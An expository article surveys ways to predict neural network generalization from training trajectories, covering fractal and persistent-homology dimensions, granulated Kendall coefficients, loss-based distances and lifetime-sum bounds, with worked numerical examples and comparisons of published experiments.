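# Predicting neural network generalization from training trajectories: topological and gradient-based measures

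## Training trajectories and the gap between training and test performance

Research on predicting generalization from training trajectories uses the path a neural network's parameters follow during training to estimate how well the network will do on new data, without looking at any test data. There are two main families of measures. One describes the shape of the path using topology and fractal geometry. The other summarizes how large the gradients along the path are, how much they vary, and how well they agree with one another. A reliable measure would let an engineer choose training settings without held-out data, but the interest is mainly theoretical. Networks with far more parameters than training examples often do well on new data, and classical learning theory does not explain why.

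### Parameters, loss and the generalization gap

A neural network computes a function that depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. This list, written w, is a point in a space with d dimensions, one per parameter. A loss function ℓ(w, z) measures how badly the network with parameters w does on an example z, such as a photograph with its correct label. For classification, the simplest choice is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. It has no useful slope, so training normally minimizes a smooth substitute such as the cross-entropy.

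Given n training examples z₁, …, zₙ, the empirical risk is the average loss over them, and the population risk is the expected loss on a fresh example from the same source:

R̂(w) = (1/n) · [ℓ(w, z₁) + … + ℓ(w, zₙ)]

R(w) = E[ℓ(w, z)]

The generalization gap, G(w) = R(w) − R̂(w), is the difference between a model's expected error on new data, R(w), and its average error on the training set, R̂(w). Researchers estimate R(w) on a test set because they can't compute it exactly without knowing the data distribution. A classifier with 100% training accuracy and 86% test accuracy has a gap of about 14 percentage points.

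Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic training method. It starts from some vector w₀, usually random, and repeats a short step: draw a batch of b training examples, compute the gradient gₖ of their average loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), and move the other way,

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η · gₖ.

η is the learning rate and b is the batch size. A smaller batch makes the gradient noisier, and a larger learning rate makes that noise move the parameters further at each step, so batch size and learning rate together control how widely the parameters move. Other optimizers, such as Adam, rescale the step for each parameter. The vectors w₀, w₁, w₂, … make up the training trajectory.

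### Why bounds over all parameter vectors fail

A generalization bound is a theorem stating that, with high probability over the draw of the training data, the gap between training and test performance is at most a given amount. The classical way to prove one is to fix a set of parameter vectors before seeing the data and bound the largest gap anywhere in the set. The bound then holds wherever in the set the optimizer ends up. If the set is the whole parameter space, the bound is very loose. *Generalization Bounds using Data-Dependent Fractal Dimensions* (Dupuis, Deligiannidis and Simsekli, 2023) gives the textbook estimate of the gap as order √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of training examples. For a classifier with 1.65 million parameters and 50,000 training images, √(d/n) is 5.7, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

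Theorists have better measures of how rich a set of models is than the number of parameters. The best known is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the models' losses can correlate with random plus and minus signs when one picks the best model for each draw of signs. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) came close to testing this directly in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing its labels with random ones. A network with 1,649,402 parameters still reached 100% training accuracy, while its test accuracy was 9.78%, which is chance level. With the true labels and no regularization, the same network reached 100% training accuracy and 85.75% test accuracy.

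The gap therefore grew from about 14 points to about 90 while the parameter space stayed the same. Any bound that depends only on the parameter space has the same value in both cases, so it must be at least as large as the larger gap. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Rademacher complexity of such networks is close to 1, its maximum, which makes the bound based on it trivial.

An obvious repair is to shrink the set to vectors that training could produce. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) gives three examples (a linear classifier, a wide network, and an infinitely wide one) in which gradient descent reaches a small test error ε but this repair fails. Even if the set contains only the classifiers that gradient descent outputs across possible training samples, any two-sided bound, meaning one that limits the absolute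 gap for all members of the set at once, is still at least about 1 − ε. The theorem concerns these particular constructions, and Nagarajan and Kolter leave open that such bounds might work when training includes explicit regularization. It therefore doesn't prove that every bound over a fixed set must be vacuous in deep learning, as Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026) claim in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*. It is still a good reason to look for something other than a smaller fixed set.

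### The trajectory as a set

The alternative is to let the set depend on the data. Run the optimizer once on the training sample S and collect the vectors it visits between two iterations t₀ and T:

W = {wₖ : t₀ ≤ k ≤ T}

The worst-case gap, G(W), is the maximum of R(w) − R̂(w) over all w in the collection W. Usually t₀ comes after the training loss has settled, so W describes the surroundings of one local minimum and leaves out the path to it. W is a set, so it holds no information about time, as Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*. Reordering the iterates therefore doesn't change any measure of the shape of W.

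Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, argue for studying a whole stretch of training, even though the user receives only one network, because without a stopping rule it is unclear which iterate to analyze, and because the path around a minimum reflects the optimizer, its settings and the dataset together. Their formalism includes the older theories as extreme cases. The worst-case gap over W is the ordinary gap of one trained network when W holds a single vector, and the classical quantity over a fixed set when W does not depend on the data. The examples of Nagarajan and Kolter do not directly rule out bounds of this kind, because their set pools classifiers trained on many different samples, whereas W comes from one sample and the bound evaluates it against that same sample.

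The cost shows up in the proof. Classical arguments treat the training examples as independent of the set, and here the examples helped to create it. In principle an optimizer could visit exactly those vectors whose training loss is misleadingly low on S. The bounds need an extra term for this, and most of the topological ones share a template, which Andreeva and colleagues state informally and Leroux and colleagues use to organize their survey. With probability at least 1 − ζ,

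G(W) ≲ √( [C(W) + I(S, W) + log(1/ζ)] / n )

Here C(W) is the complexity of the trajectory, which the papers measure in different ways and which is their main difference. An early choice was a fractal dimension computed through persistent homology, which records the scales at which separate clusters of points merge. I(S, W) is the dependence of the trajectory on the data, usually a form of mutual information. Tuci and colleagues avoid this term by assuming that replacing training examples changes the losses along the trajectory only a little. The last term depends on the confidence level and is small. For ζ = 0.05 and n = 50,000, it contributes less than 0.01 by itself. The sign ≲ omits constants such as the maximum possible loss.

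The theorem gives a reason to study C(W), but it can't be used to predict the size of the gap, because no one knows how to compute the dependence term I(S, W) for the optimizers in common use, and it can be infinite. A trajectory could have low complexity and a large dependence term, in which case the bound would allow a large gap. Andreeva and colleagues accordingly describe their main goal as demonstrating a correlation with the generalization error, so most of the evidence has to come from experiments.

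Many of the bounds behind gradient measures concern the single parameter vector that training returns. They limit its average gap over random samples and training runs, rather than the worst gap over a set of vectors. They start from a result, set out in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025), that this average gap is small when the final parameters carry little information about the training data. Each optimizer step can pass some information from the data into the parameters, and with suitable noise in the steps, the size or variance of the gradients limits how much, whatever the shape of W.

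### The usual experiment

Most of the topological papers follow a protocol like the one used by Dupuis and colleagues, who train a network with plain SGD at a constant learning rate until it is near a local minimum. They then run 5,000 more iterations, store the parameter vector after each one, and compute the complexity of those 5,000 points. They repeat this for all 36 combinations of six learning rates and six batch sizes, and check whether combinations with higher complexity also have larger gaps between training and test performance. For their smaller networks, trained on handwritten digits and house prices, they ran the whole grid with ten random seeds, for a total of 360 runs per network and dataset.

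Storing 5,000 copies of a network with 1.65 million parameters takes about 33 gigabytes at standard 32-bit precision, and the shape measures require the distance between every pair of copies, about 12.5 million pairs in all. These demands partly explain why the early experiments used small networks.

Birdal, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks*, used only the last 200 iterates for most networks and the last 1,000 for AlexNet, an older image classifier. Andreeva and colleagues started from already trained weights and varied the learning rate and batch size only from there, mostly with Adam. Their grid tests how these settings affect continued training near a minimum, whereas in Dupuis and colleagues' design the settings also determine which minimum the network reaches. Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024), in *On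 the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, used a design close to that of Dupuis and colleagues and left out dropout and weight decay, two common regularizers, to stay within the theory's assumptions.

When every network in a grid reaches 100% training accuracy, as in the AlexNet experiment of Tan and colleagues, the gap between training and test accuracy equals the test error, so a measure that ranks the gaps correctly also ranks the networks by test accuracy. When some networks fall short of 100%, the two rankings can differ.

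The papers also disagree about which gap to report, although the template concerns the worst case:

- Birdal and colleagues use training accuracy minus test accuracy. Dupuis and colleagues and Tan and colleagues do the same for classification and use the difference in loss for regression.
- Andreeva and colleagues evaluate the test risk every 100 iterations, take the worst value, and subtract the final training risk.
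- Tuci and colleagues track both risks at every iteration and take the largest difference, which is the closest to the definition of G(W).

Suppose a network has training errors of 1, 4 and 0% at three checkpoints and test errors of 12, 14 and 10%. The final gap is 10 points, the second method gives 14, and the third gives 11. Near a minimum, the training error barely changes, so the second and third methods should give nearly the same result. Andreeva and colleagues report that their main conclusions hold when they use the final gap instead. For classification, Dupuis and colleagues compute complexity from the cross-entropy but compare it with the gap in accuracy.

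### Rank correlation coefficients

Since the bounds do not predict a number, the experiments ask only whether a measure puts networks in the right order. Spearman's coefficient ρ replaces each value by its rank and computes the ordinary correlation of the ranks. Kendall's coefficient τ looks at pairs of networks. A pair agrees if the network with the larger measure also has the larger gap, and disagrees if the order is reversed. Then

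τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs.

Both coefficients run from −1, for a reversed order, to +1, for a perfect one. Both can also be high for a measure that reflects only one training setting, such as network depth. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) showed this in a study of over 40 measures on more than 10,000 convolutional networks. An artificial measure that records a network's depth perfectly, but is random among networks of equal depth, would score τ = 0.362 on those networks.

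The granulated Kendall coefficient addresses this problem. For each hyperparameter, ψ is the average of the τ values computed within groups of networks that differ only in that hyperparameter. It shows how well the measure ranks that hyperparameter's effect. Ψ is the average of ψ over all the hyperparameters. For the depth measure, Ψ is only 0.11.

A grid of four networks is enough to see the difference:

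| | Small batch | Large batch |
|---|---|---|
| **Low learning rate** | gap 4, measure 3 | gap 3, measure 4 |
| **High learning rate** | gap 2, measure 1 | gap 1, measure 2 |

Of the six pairs, the two that share a row disagree and the other four agree, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33, and Spearman's ρ is 0.6. The two pairs that share a column differ only in learning rate, and both agree, so ψ for the learning rate is +1. The pairs that share a row differ only in batch size, and both disagree, so ψ for the batch size is −1. The average, Ψ, is 0. Someone who saw only τ or ρ might think the measure mildly useful for choosing a batch size, but using it would lead them to the wrong choice in both rows.

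This pattern occurs in practice. For a vision transformer (an image classifier built on the architecture of language models) trained on CIFAR-10, Andreeva and colleagues report that a persistent homology dimension scored 0.93 when only the learning rate varied and −0.67 when only the batch size did. Its Ψ was only 0.13, but its τ was 0.61. τ can stay high despite the negative batch-size result partly because 450 of the 630 pairs in a 6 × 6 grid differ in both settings. If the learning rate has the stronger effect, it will determine the order of most of those pairs.

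Tan and colleagues object that the averaging in Ψ can hide strong correlations at particular settings behind weak ones elsewhere. In the four-network example, Ψ = 0 looks the same as no relationship. The separate ψ values are more informative where a paper gives them, but even they cannot show whether a measure has anything to do with generalization. When only the learning rate varies, it may be changing both the measure and the gap. Jiang and colleagues call their coefficient only a small step towards causal claims.

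## Fractal dimension of a trajectory, measured by persistent homology

### Heavy-tailed noise and rough paths

*Hausdorff Dimension, Heavy Tails, and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Şimşekli, Sener and colleagues, 2020) proposed using a fractal dimension as the complexity C(W) of a training trajectory. The idea grew out of a debate about the noise in small-batch gradients, which differ from the gradient of the full training loss by a random error. Many theorists model this error as Gaussian, but measurements on real networks had suggested a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large errors are far more common. The tail index β, between 0 and 2, describes how heavy the tails are. At β = 2 the distribution is Gaussian. Below 2 its variance is infinite, and very large errors become more frequent as β falls.

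Şimşekli and colleagues model SGD as a continuous-time process with three parts: a pull down the gradient, Gaussian jitter, and heavy-tailed jumps. This is a Feller process, a random process whose next move depends only on its current position. Near a given point, the Feller processes they consider behave like processes with independent increments, for which known results in probability theory link the tail index to the geometry of the path.

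The link is the Hausdorff dimension. To define it, we cover a set with pieces of diameter less than δ, add up the diameters raised to a power s, and take the smallest total over all such covers. As δ shrinks to zero, the limit of this total is infinite for small s and zero for large s, and the dimension is the value of s at which it switches. A line has dimension 1 and a plane has dimension 2, but rough sets can have dimensions in between. A path driven purely by heavy-tailed jumps has dimension β in any space with at least two dimensions, even one with 20 million.

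Heavier tails mean a lower dimension because a heavy-tailed path jitters in one small region, jumps far away, and jitters again there. This forms tight clusters with empty space between them, which take fewer small balls to cover than a Gaussian path does. If the generalization gap grows with the dimension, networks trained with occasional large jumps should generalize better.

### The covering argument

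To see why the gap should grow with the dimension, suppose for now that W is a fixed, bounded set of parameter vectors and that the loss lies between 0 and B. Suppose also that the loss is L-Lipschitz, meaning that moving the parameters by a distance r changes the loss on any example by at most L · r. The proof has four steps.

1. Cover W with N(δ) balls of radius δ. Every vector in W lies within δ of some centre, so its training loss and its expected loss each differ from the centre's by at most Lδ. Its gap differs from the centre's gap by at most 2Lδ.
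2. At a single centre c, the training loss is an average of n independent numbers. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often such an average strays from its expected value: the probability that |R(c) − R̂(c)| ≥ ε is at most 2 · exp(−2nε²/B²).
3. The probability that this happens at one or more of the centres is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, 2N(δ) · exp(−2nε²/B²). This step is the union bound.
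4. Set that sum equal to ζ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − ζ, every w in W satisfies

|R(w) − R̂(w)| ≤ B · √( [log(2N(δ)) + log(1/ζ)] / (2n) ) + 2Lδ.

The size of W now matters only through log N(δ). For a solid ball in d dimensions, N(δ) grows like (1/δ)ᵈ as δ shrinks, so its logarithm is about d · log(1/δ), and the bound is the classical √(d/n) up to a logarithmic factor. For a thinner set the number of balls grows more slowly. The upper box dimension, D, measures how fast:

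D = lim sup log N(δ) / log(1/δ), as δ → 0.

A set with box dimension D needs roughly (1/δ)ᴰ balls however many coordinates its points have, so D takes the place of the parameter count. With δ = 1/(L√n), Şimşekli and colleagues obtain, for large enough n,

|R(w) − R̂(w)| ≤ B · √( [2D · log(nL²) + log(1/ζ)] / n ).

With 50,000 training examples, B = 1, L = 1 and ζ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 27 when D is 1.65 million and 0.03 when D is 2. Raising L to a million increases the result for D = 2 only to 0.06, because L appears inside a logarithm. These numbers illustrate the formula and are not guarantees for a real network, since the theorem holds only above some unknown value of n.

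Two gaps remain between this argument and a training run. First, steps 2 and 3 require centres chosen independently of the data, but a trajectory depends on the data. Şimşekli and colleagues add a constant to account for this dependence, a forerunner of the mutual information term in later bounds, and acknowledge that their condition on it is hard to verify in practice. The version published in 2020 contained an error in this theorem, which they later corrected. Second, the covering argument uses the box dimension, while the results on random processes give the Hausdorff dimension, which can be smaller. To equate the two, the theory assumes Ahlfors regularity, which roughly means that the set is equally thick everywhere.

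### Testing the heavy-tail theory

Şimşekli and colleagues tested the theory on VGG networks, which are convolutional image classifiers, with 4 to 19 layers and between 1.3 and 20 million parameters. They trained each on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) at various learning rates and batch sizes, estimated a tail index for each layer from the last epoch, and took the largest as their estimate of the dimension. Networks with larger estimates had larger gaps between training and test accuracy. The 4-layer network had the fewest parameters, which would suggest the smallest gap, but its estimated dimension was markedly higher and its gap larger than those of the deeper networks. For comparison, they also tried the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which correlated with the gap only in the networks with 16 and 19 layers.

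These experiments measure tail indices, not the dimension of a path. They convert the indices into a dimension using the model and the additional assumption that all parameters in a layer share one index. Some estimates exceeded 2, which the model does not allow and which Şimşekli and colleagues attribute to the estimator.

The continuous-time model is also open to doubt because such approximations usually need unrealistically small learning rates, as Camuto, Deligiannidis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fractal Structure and Generalization Properties of Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*. They analyze the actual steps of SGD instead, and replace the path with the stationary distribution, which the parameters settle into after infinitely many steps.

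A simple case has one parameter and two training examples, with losses w²/2 and w²/2 − w. With batch size 1 and learning rate 2/3, each step sends w at random to either w/3 or w/3 + 2/3. Repeating these two maps produces the Cantor set, the fractal left when one removes the middle third of an interval, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. Its dimension is log 2 / log 3, about 0.63. Ordinary SGD can therefore produce a fractal without heavy-tailed noise.

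Camuto and colleagues use the dimension of the stationary distribution to bound the generalization gap of one weight vector drawn from it, rather than the worst gap along a path. If every batch contains the whole dataset, training is deterministic and, in their least-squares example, converges to a single point. The dimension is then zero, but the bound may still be useless because the constant for dependence on the data can be arbitrarily large.

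### Spanning trees and merging clusters

Birdal and colleagues estimate the dimension from the stored parameter vectors, without modeling the noise. Counting balls is impractical in a space with millions of dimensions, so they use distances between pairs of points.

The measurement uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the least total length that connects all the points in a finite set. For K points, the tree has K − 1 links. A standard way to find it is to go through all pairs of points from closest to farthest, linking two points only if earlier links do not already connect them.

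Persistent homology of degree 0 carries the same information. Start with every point as its own cluster and let a scale t grow from zero, joining two clusters as soon as some point of one is within distance t of some point of the other. Persistent homology of degree 0 records the values of t at which clusters merge. A merge happens exactly when the next shortest link has its ends in different clusters, which is also when the procedure for building the tree keeps a link. As Tan and colleagues note, tree edges and merges therefore correspond one to one. (Some definitions grow a ball around each point and record its radius, which is half the distance. This rescales all the values equally and does not affect the dimension.)

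For the points 0, 1, 3 and 7 on a line, 0 and 1 merge at scale 1, the point 3 joins them at scale 2, and the point 7 joins at scale 4. The distance between 0 and 3 doesn't cause a merge, because those points are already in the same cluster at scale 3. The edges that join clusters have lengths 1, 2 and 4.

The lifetime sum E_α is the sum of the edge lengths, each raised to the power α. For edges of length 1, 2 and 4, E₁ = 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 and E₂ = 1 + 4 + 16 = 21. A larger α gives more weight to long edges.

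The PH dimension of a set is the smallest α (strictly, the infimum) for which E_α is bounded over all finite subsets of the set. For example, a line segment of length 1 has PH dimension 1. The tree on any finite set of its points is never longer than the segment, so E₁ is at most 1. For α = 1/2, n evenly spaced points give n − 1 edges of length 1/(n − 1), so E_α = √(n − 1), which grows without limit as n increases. E_α is unbounded in the same way for every α below 1.

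For bounded sets of parameter vectors, the PH dimension always equals the upper box dimension, D. We can show that it can't be smaller than D. Suppose we pick as many points of the set as possible with every two at least δ apart. Up to constants, the number of points equals the number of balls of radius δ needed to cover the set, about (1/δ)ᴰ. Every edge of their tree is at least δ long, so E_α is at least about (1/δ)ᴰ · δ^α. If α is less than D, this grows without limit as δ shrinks, so the PH dimension must be at least D.

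For the other direction, suppose we delete all edges longer than δ from the tree on any finite subset. The remaining clusters are more than δ apart, so picking one point from each gives, as before, a collection with at most about (1/δ)ᴰ members. The tree therefore had at most about (1/δ)ᴰ edges longer than δ. Because this holds at every scale δ, E_α stays bounded whenever α exceeds D. The original set has to be bounded because otherwise it could contain infinitely many points at least δ apart.

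Kozma, Lotker and Stupp proved the theorem in *The minimal spanning tree and the upper box dimension*, as Schweinhart (2018) explains in *Persistent Homology and the Upper Box Dimension*. The theorem applies only to persistent homology of degree 0, which records clusters. Degree 1, which records loops, gives a straight line a dimension of 0 instead of 1.

This theorem lets Birdal and colleagues put the PH dimension directly into the bound of Şimşekli and colleagues. The resulting bound no longer requires the Feller process or Ahlfors regularity, but it still requires a Lipschitz loss and the condition on how the trajectory depends on the data.

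### Estimating the dimension from stored iterates

The definition involves every finite subset of an infinite set, which no computer can check. Birdal and colleagues look instead at how fast E_α grows as the number of points increases. For n points from a set of dimension D, and α less than D, they show that E_α is at most a constant times n^(1 − α/D), with a little slack in the exponent. On logarithmic axes, this is a line of slope m = 1 − α/D, and solving for D gives α/(1 − m). Their procedure is as follows:

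1. Store the last K parameter vectors of the training run and choose α. They use α = 1.
2. Draw n of these vectors at random, starting with a small n.
3. Compute the merge scales of the sample by persistent homology and add them up to get E_α.
4. Increase n by a fixed amount and repeat until n reaches K.
5. Fit a straight line to log E_α against log n, and call its slope m.
6. Report α/(1 − m) as the dimension.

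On a line segment, the total length of the tree levels off at the segment's length, so the slope is 0 and the estimate is 1/(1 − 0) = 1. In a filled square, n evenly spread points are about 1/√n apart, so the tree's roughly n edges have a total length near √n. The slope is 1/2, and the estimate is 1/(1 − 1/2) = 2.

With few points, the estimate can be inaccurate even for a square, whose dimension is 2. A 10 × 10 grid in a unit square has a minimum spanning tree of length 11, and a 20 × 20 grid has one of length 21. The slope of log length against log number of points is 0.47, which gives a dimension of 1.87. Grids of 10,000 and 40,000 points give 1.99.

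Three properties of the estimate affect how to interpret the experiments. First, the theorem gives only an upper bound on E_α, so it implies that D is at least α/(1 − m). Whether the two are equal depends on how the points are spread. Second, the method requires α to be smaller than the dimension. With α = 1, it assigns a Cantor set dimension 1, because the total length of the set's tree levels off just as a segment's does. Third, trajectories of the same shape get the same dimension whatever their size, because multiplying every distance by a constant shifts log E_α without changing the slope.

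Birdal and colleagues checked the estimator on simulated heavy-tailed paths in 128 dimensions, where the true dimension equals the tail index. With tail indices from 1 to 2 and between 100 and 1,500 points, the estimates were close to the true dimension but slightly high, and they became smoother as the number of points grew. When α was varied from 0.5 to 2.5, the estimates formed a U-shaped curve. They kept α = 1 because it worked reasonably well and choosing the best value would require knowing the true dimension.

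### The first experiments with PH dimension

Birdal and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 5 and 7 layers, a 9-layer convolutional network, and AlexNet. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes). They varied the learning rate between 0.001 and 0.1 and used several batch sizes. Across these networks, a lower estimated dimension generally went with higher test accuracy. For AlexNet they also compared the optimizers SGD, Adam, and RMSProp, and the generalization gap tended to rise with the dimension under all three.

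Their numerical evidence is more limited than their plots. For AlexNet trained with SGD, Kendall's τ was 0.933 at batch size 64, 0.357 at batch size 100 and 0.733 at batch size 128. If there are no ties, the dimension put about 97%, 68% and 87% of pairs of networks in the right order. Each value was calculated from networks with the same batch size, so it mainly shows that the dimension followed the effect of the learning rate. They report no coefficient for networks that differ in batch size.

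They also plotted the distances between the last 200 parameter vectors. When the dimension was low, the plots showed blocks of vectors close to one another, as expected from a path that jitters, jumps and jitters again. The dimension estimates fit the heavy-tail model less well. In one set of runs with LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, they ranged from 3.21 to 4.2, although under the model the dimension can be at most 2. Upward bias from small samples may explain part of this, but real trajectories may also not be much like the model.

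Those LeNet-5 runs come from a more direct test, in which Birdal and colleagues penalized the dimension during training. The estimate is differentiable, so they could add it to the loss, computing it over a sliding window of recent parameter vectors (for example, the latest 50). They trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with ten trials. The penalty lowered the dimension at all five learning rates they list and improved test accuracy, most clearly where ordinary training converged poorly.

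An intervention like this is better evidence than a correlation, though Birdal and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. The dimension fell most, from 4.2 to 3.75, at a learning rate of 0.01, the only rate at which they found no statistically significant difference in accuracy. If the dimension were what mattered, one would expect the biggest effect there. The penalty also changes every parameter update, and they compared it only with training without a penalty, so some other effect of the altered updates could explain the improvement.

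### Measuring distance by the loss

All of these methods measure the Euclidean distance between parameter vectors, which is only indirectly related to the functions the networks compute. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections doesn't change a network's function, but it can move the parameter vector far from the original. To relate distances between parameters to differences in loss, the proofs assume that the loss is Lipschitz in the parameters, which is a poor fit for deep networks. No single Lipschitz constant L works over an unbounded parameter space, and even over a bounded one, L typically grows exponentially with the number of layers.

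Dupuis and colleagues replace the Euclidean distance with the average absolute difference in loss over the training examples:

ρ(w, w′) = (1/n) · [ |ℓ(w, z₁) − ℓ(w′, z₁)| + … + |ℓ(w, zₙ) − ℓ(w′, zₙ)| ]

Suppose a network has losses of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on three examples, and another has 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9. The absolute differences are 0.2, 0.3 and 0, so the distance between the networks is their average, about 0.17. The average losses, 0.50 and 0.47, are much closer together because the differences partly cancel when the losses are averaged first. This loss-based distance is a pseudometric, so two different parameter vectors can be at distance zero, such as those of a network and its copy with swapped units. Dupuis and colleagues prove that the PH dimension still equals the box dimension in this setting, so only the distances used by the estimator have to change.

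The new distance removes the Lipschitz assumption, so the loss need only be continuous and bounded, apart from some technical conditions. In step 1 of the covering argument, the training losses of two vectors within distance δ now differ by at most δ by definition. The expected losses are harder to bound because the distance involves only the training examples. The proof therefore cuts the trajectory into about √n slices according to expected loss, which varies by only about B/√n within each slice, and covers each slice separately. These slices cannot be computed in practice because the expected loss is unknown, but the proof only requires that they exist.

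However, the term for the dependence on the data is more complicated, because the data now affect both the trajectory and the distances. Dupuis and colleagues also prove a version with a simpler term under an extra stability assumption, but its bound shrinks more slowly than 1/√n as the training set size n grows. *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory* (2024) restores the 1/√n rate for the same dimension by assuming that the ball counts approach their limit at a similar speed for all n.

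The bigger practical advantage is probably that the distance reflects the loss at all. The Lipschitz constant enters the bound of Şimşekli and colleagues only through its logarithm, so even a very large constant has a limited effect on it.

Dupuis and colleagues compared the two distances on the 6 × 6 grid of learning rates and batch sizes. The table shows how well each version of the PH dimension ranked the gaps.

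| Network and dataset | ρ, Euclidean | ρ, loss-based | Ψ, Euclidean | Ψ, loss-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, house prices | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| 7 layers, house prices | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| 5 layers, MNIST | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 7 layers, MNIST | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The loss-based version does better in every row. The improvement in Ψ, the average that separates the effects of learning rate and batch size, is large for the 7-layer network on house prices and small elsewhere. On MNIST, the differences in Ψ are smaller than the variation between random seeds. When Tan and colleagues repeated the grid, they found similar values for the smaller networks but a negative correlation for the loss-based dimension on AlexNet.

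Both versions did worst at the highest learning rates and smallest batch sizes, where noise is strongest. Dupuis and colleagues suspect that the trajectories there are more complex and that 5,000 points are too few to estimate their dimension. The loss-based distance also requires computing the loss of every stored network on every training example, but using a random 40% of the examples gave almost the same estimated dimension.

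### Finite trajectories have dimension zero

These theorems don't match the computations, because a box dimension is a limit as the balls become infinitely small, and a computation uses only finitely many vectors. For 5,000 stored vectors, once δ is smaller than the shortest distance between them, each vector needs its own ball. The count stays at 5,000 while log(1/δ) keeps growing, so the ratio of the logarithms goes to zero. The PH dimension is also zero, because a finite set has only finitely many subsets, which keeps E_α bounded. Applied literally, the theorems give every stored training run dimension zero, so the dimension can't explain why some runs generalize better than others.

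Dupuis and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. They treat the stored vectors as an approximation to an infinite trajectory, and point out that the PH dimension of an infinite set is defined through its finite subsets. That is a reasonable defence if an infinite trajectory exists, as it does in the continuous-time model. But real SGD takes discrete steps, and it's unclear which infinite set the stored vectors approximate. Şimşekli and colleagues suggest joining consecutive vectors with straight lines, but a finite chain of line segments always has dimension 1 (or 0 if the parameters never move), so the dimension again doesn't distinguish between runs. The stationary distribution of Camuto and colleagues can be a true fractal, but training reaches it only in the limit of infinitely many steps.

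The loss-based distance has a similar problem if it uses the 0–1 loss. Each network then corresponds to a list of n zeros and ones, and there are only finitely many such lists, so the dimension would be zero even for an infinite trajectory. Dupuis and colleagues therefore compute the dimension from the cross-entropy.

For a finite set, steps 2 to 4 of the covering argument work without balls or dimension. With 5,000 vectors chosen independently of the data, 50,000 training examples and the 0–1 loss, they give a 95% probability that no gap exceeds 1.1 percentage points. Real gaps are often much larger, such as the 14 points that Zhang and colleagues observed on CIFAR-10 with true labels. The number of stored vectors can't account for a gap of that size, so most of it must come from the trajectory's dependence on the training data, which the dimension does not measure.

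The estimator still measures a real property of the stored vectors, namely how the length of their spanning tree grows with the number of points over the range of distances that the run covers. That growth may well be related to generalization, but the theorems about dimension do not prove that it is. Later work avoids the problem by proving bounds directly for quantities that are meaningful for a finite set, such as the lifetime sum.

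## Lifetime sums and positive magnitude for finite trajectories

Andreeva and colleagues used the lifetime sum of the whole stored trajectory as the measure, rather than using it to estimate a dimension, and proved a generalization bound that contains it directly. They did the same for positive magnitude, which is roughly the number of distinct points the trajectory appears to have at a chosen scale.

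### The lifetime-sum bound

For any α between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − ζ,

G(W) ≤ 2B · √( 2 · log(1 + K · E_α) / n ) + 2B/√n + 3B · √( [I(S, W) + log(1/ζ)] / (2n) ),

where K = 2 · (2L√n / B)^α, B is the maximum loss, and L limits how fast the losses change with distance. The first term grows with the lifetime sum. The second is the error from replacing each vector by a nearby centre, as in the covering argument. The third contains the dependence term, here the total mutual information.

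The proof bounds the number of balls needed to cover the trajectory by the length of its spanning tree. It places as many non-overlapping balls of radius r as possible around stored vectors. If there are at least two, the tree has to leave each ball to reach the others, which takes a length of at least r, and at most two balls can share the same stretch of tree. With P balls, the tree's length E₁ is therefore at least P · r/2. Balls of twice the radius around the same vectors cover the trajectory, so a short tree means few balls suffice. The argument fails for α above 1, because many tiny edges could then cross the same distance while adding almost nothing to the sum. Andreeva and colleagues use α = 1.

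Under the loss-based distance, L is 1 by definition, and the only other substantial assumption is that the loss is bounded. The 0–1 loss is bounded, and it no longer causes the problem it caused for the dimension. With this loss, the distance between two networks is the fraction of training examples that exactly one of them classifies correctly. The bound also holds for any optimizer, including Adam. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) extends the bound to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

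Tightly clustered vectors give a small sum because most of the tree's edges lie inside clusters and are short. Suppose 5,000 vectors form two clusters one unit apart, with edges of length 0.001 inside each. The tree has 4,998 short edges and one long edge, so E₁ is about 6. If every edge were 0.1 long, E₁ would be about 500. On a simulated trajectory that Leroux and colleagues use as an illustration, the longest tenth of the edges make up most of the sum.

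The bound hardly reflects this difference because E₁ appears inside a logarithm. With 50,000 training examples and B = L = 1, the first term is 3.7 percentage points when E₁ is 6 and 4.6 when it is 500. Counting the 5,000 vectors, without using the distances between them, also gives a first term of 3.7 points and makes the second term unnecessary. With these constants, the lifetime sum improves on counting only if E₁ is below about 0.15. The theorem gives a reason to expect larger gaps with longer trees, but it can't explain ten-point differences between networks unless the mutual information also differs.

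Unlike the PH dimension, the lifetime sum E₁ depends on the scale of the trajectory as well as its shape, so doubling all the distances doubles E₁. The sum also tends to increase with the number of stored vectors, so comparisons only make sense between runs that store the same number.

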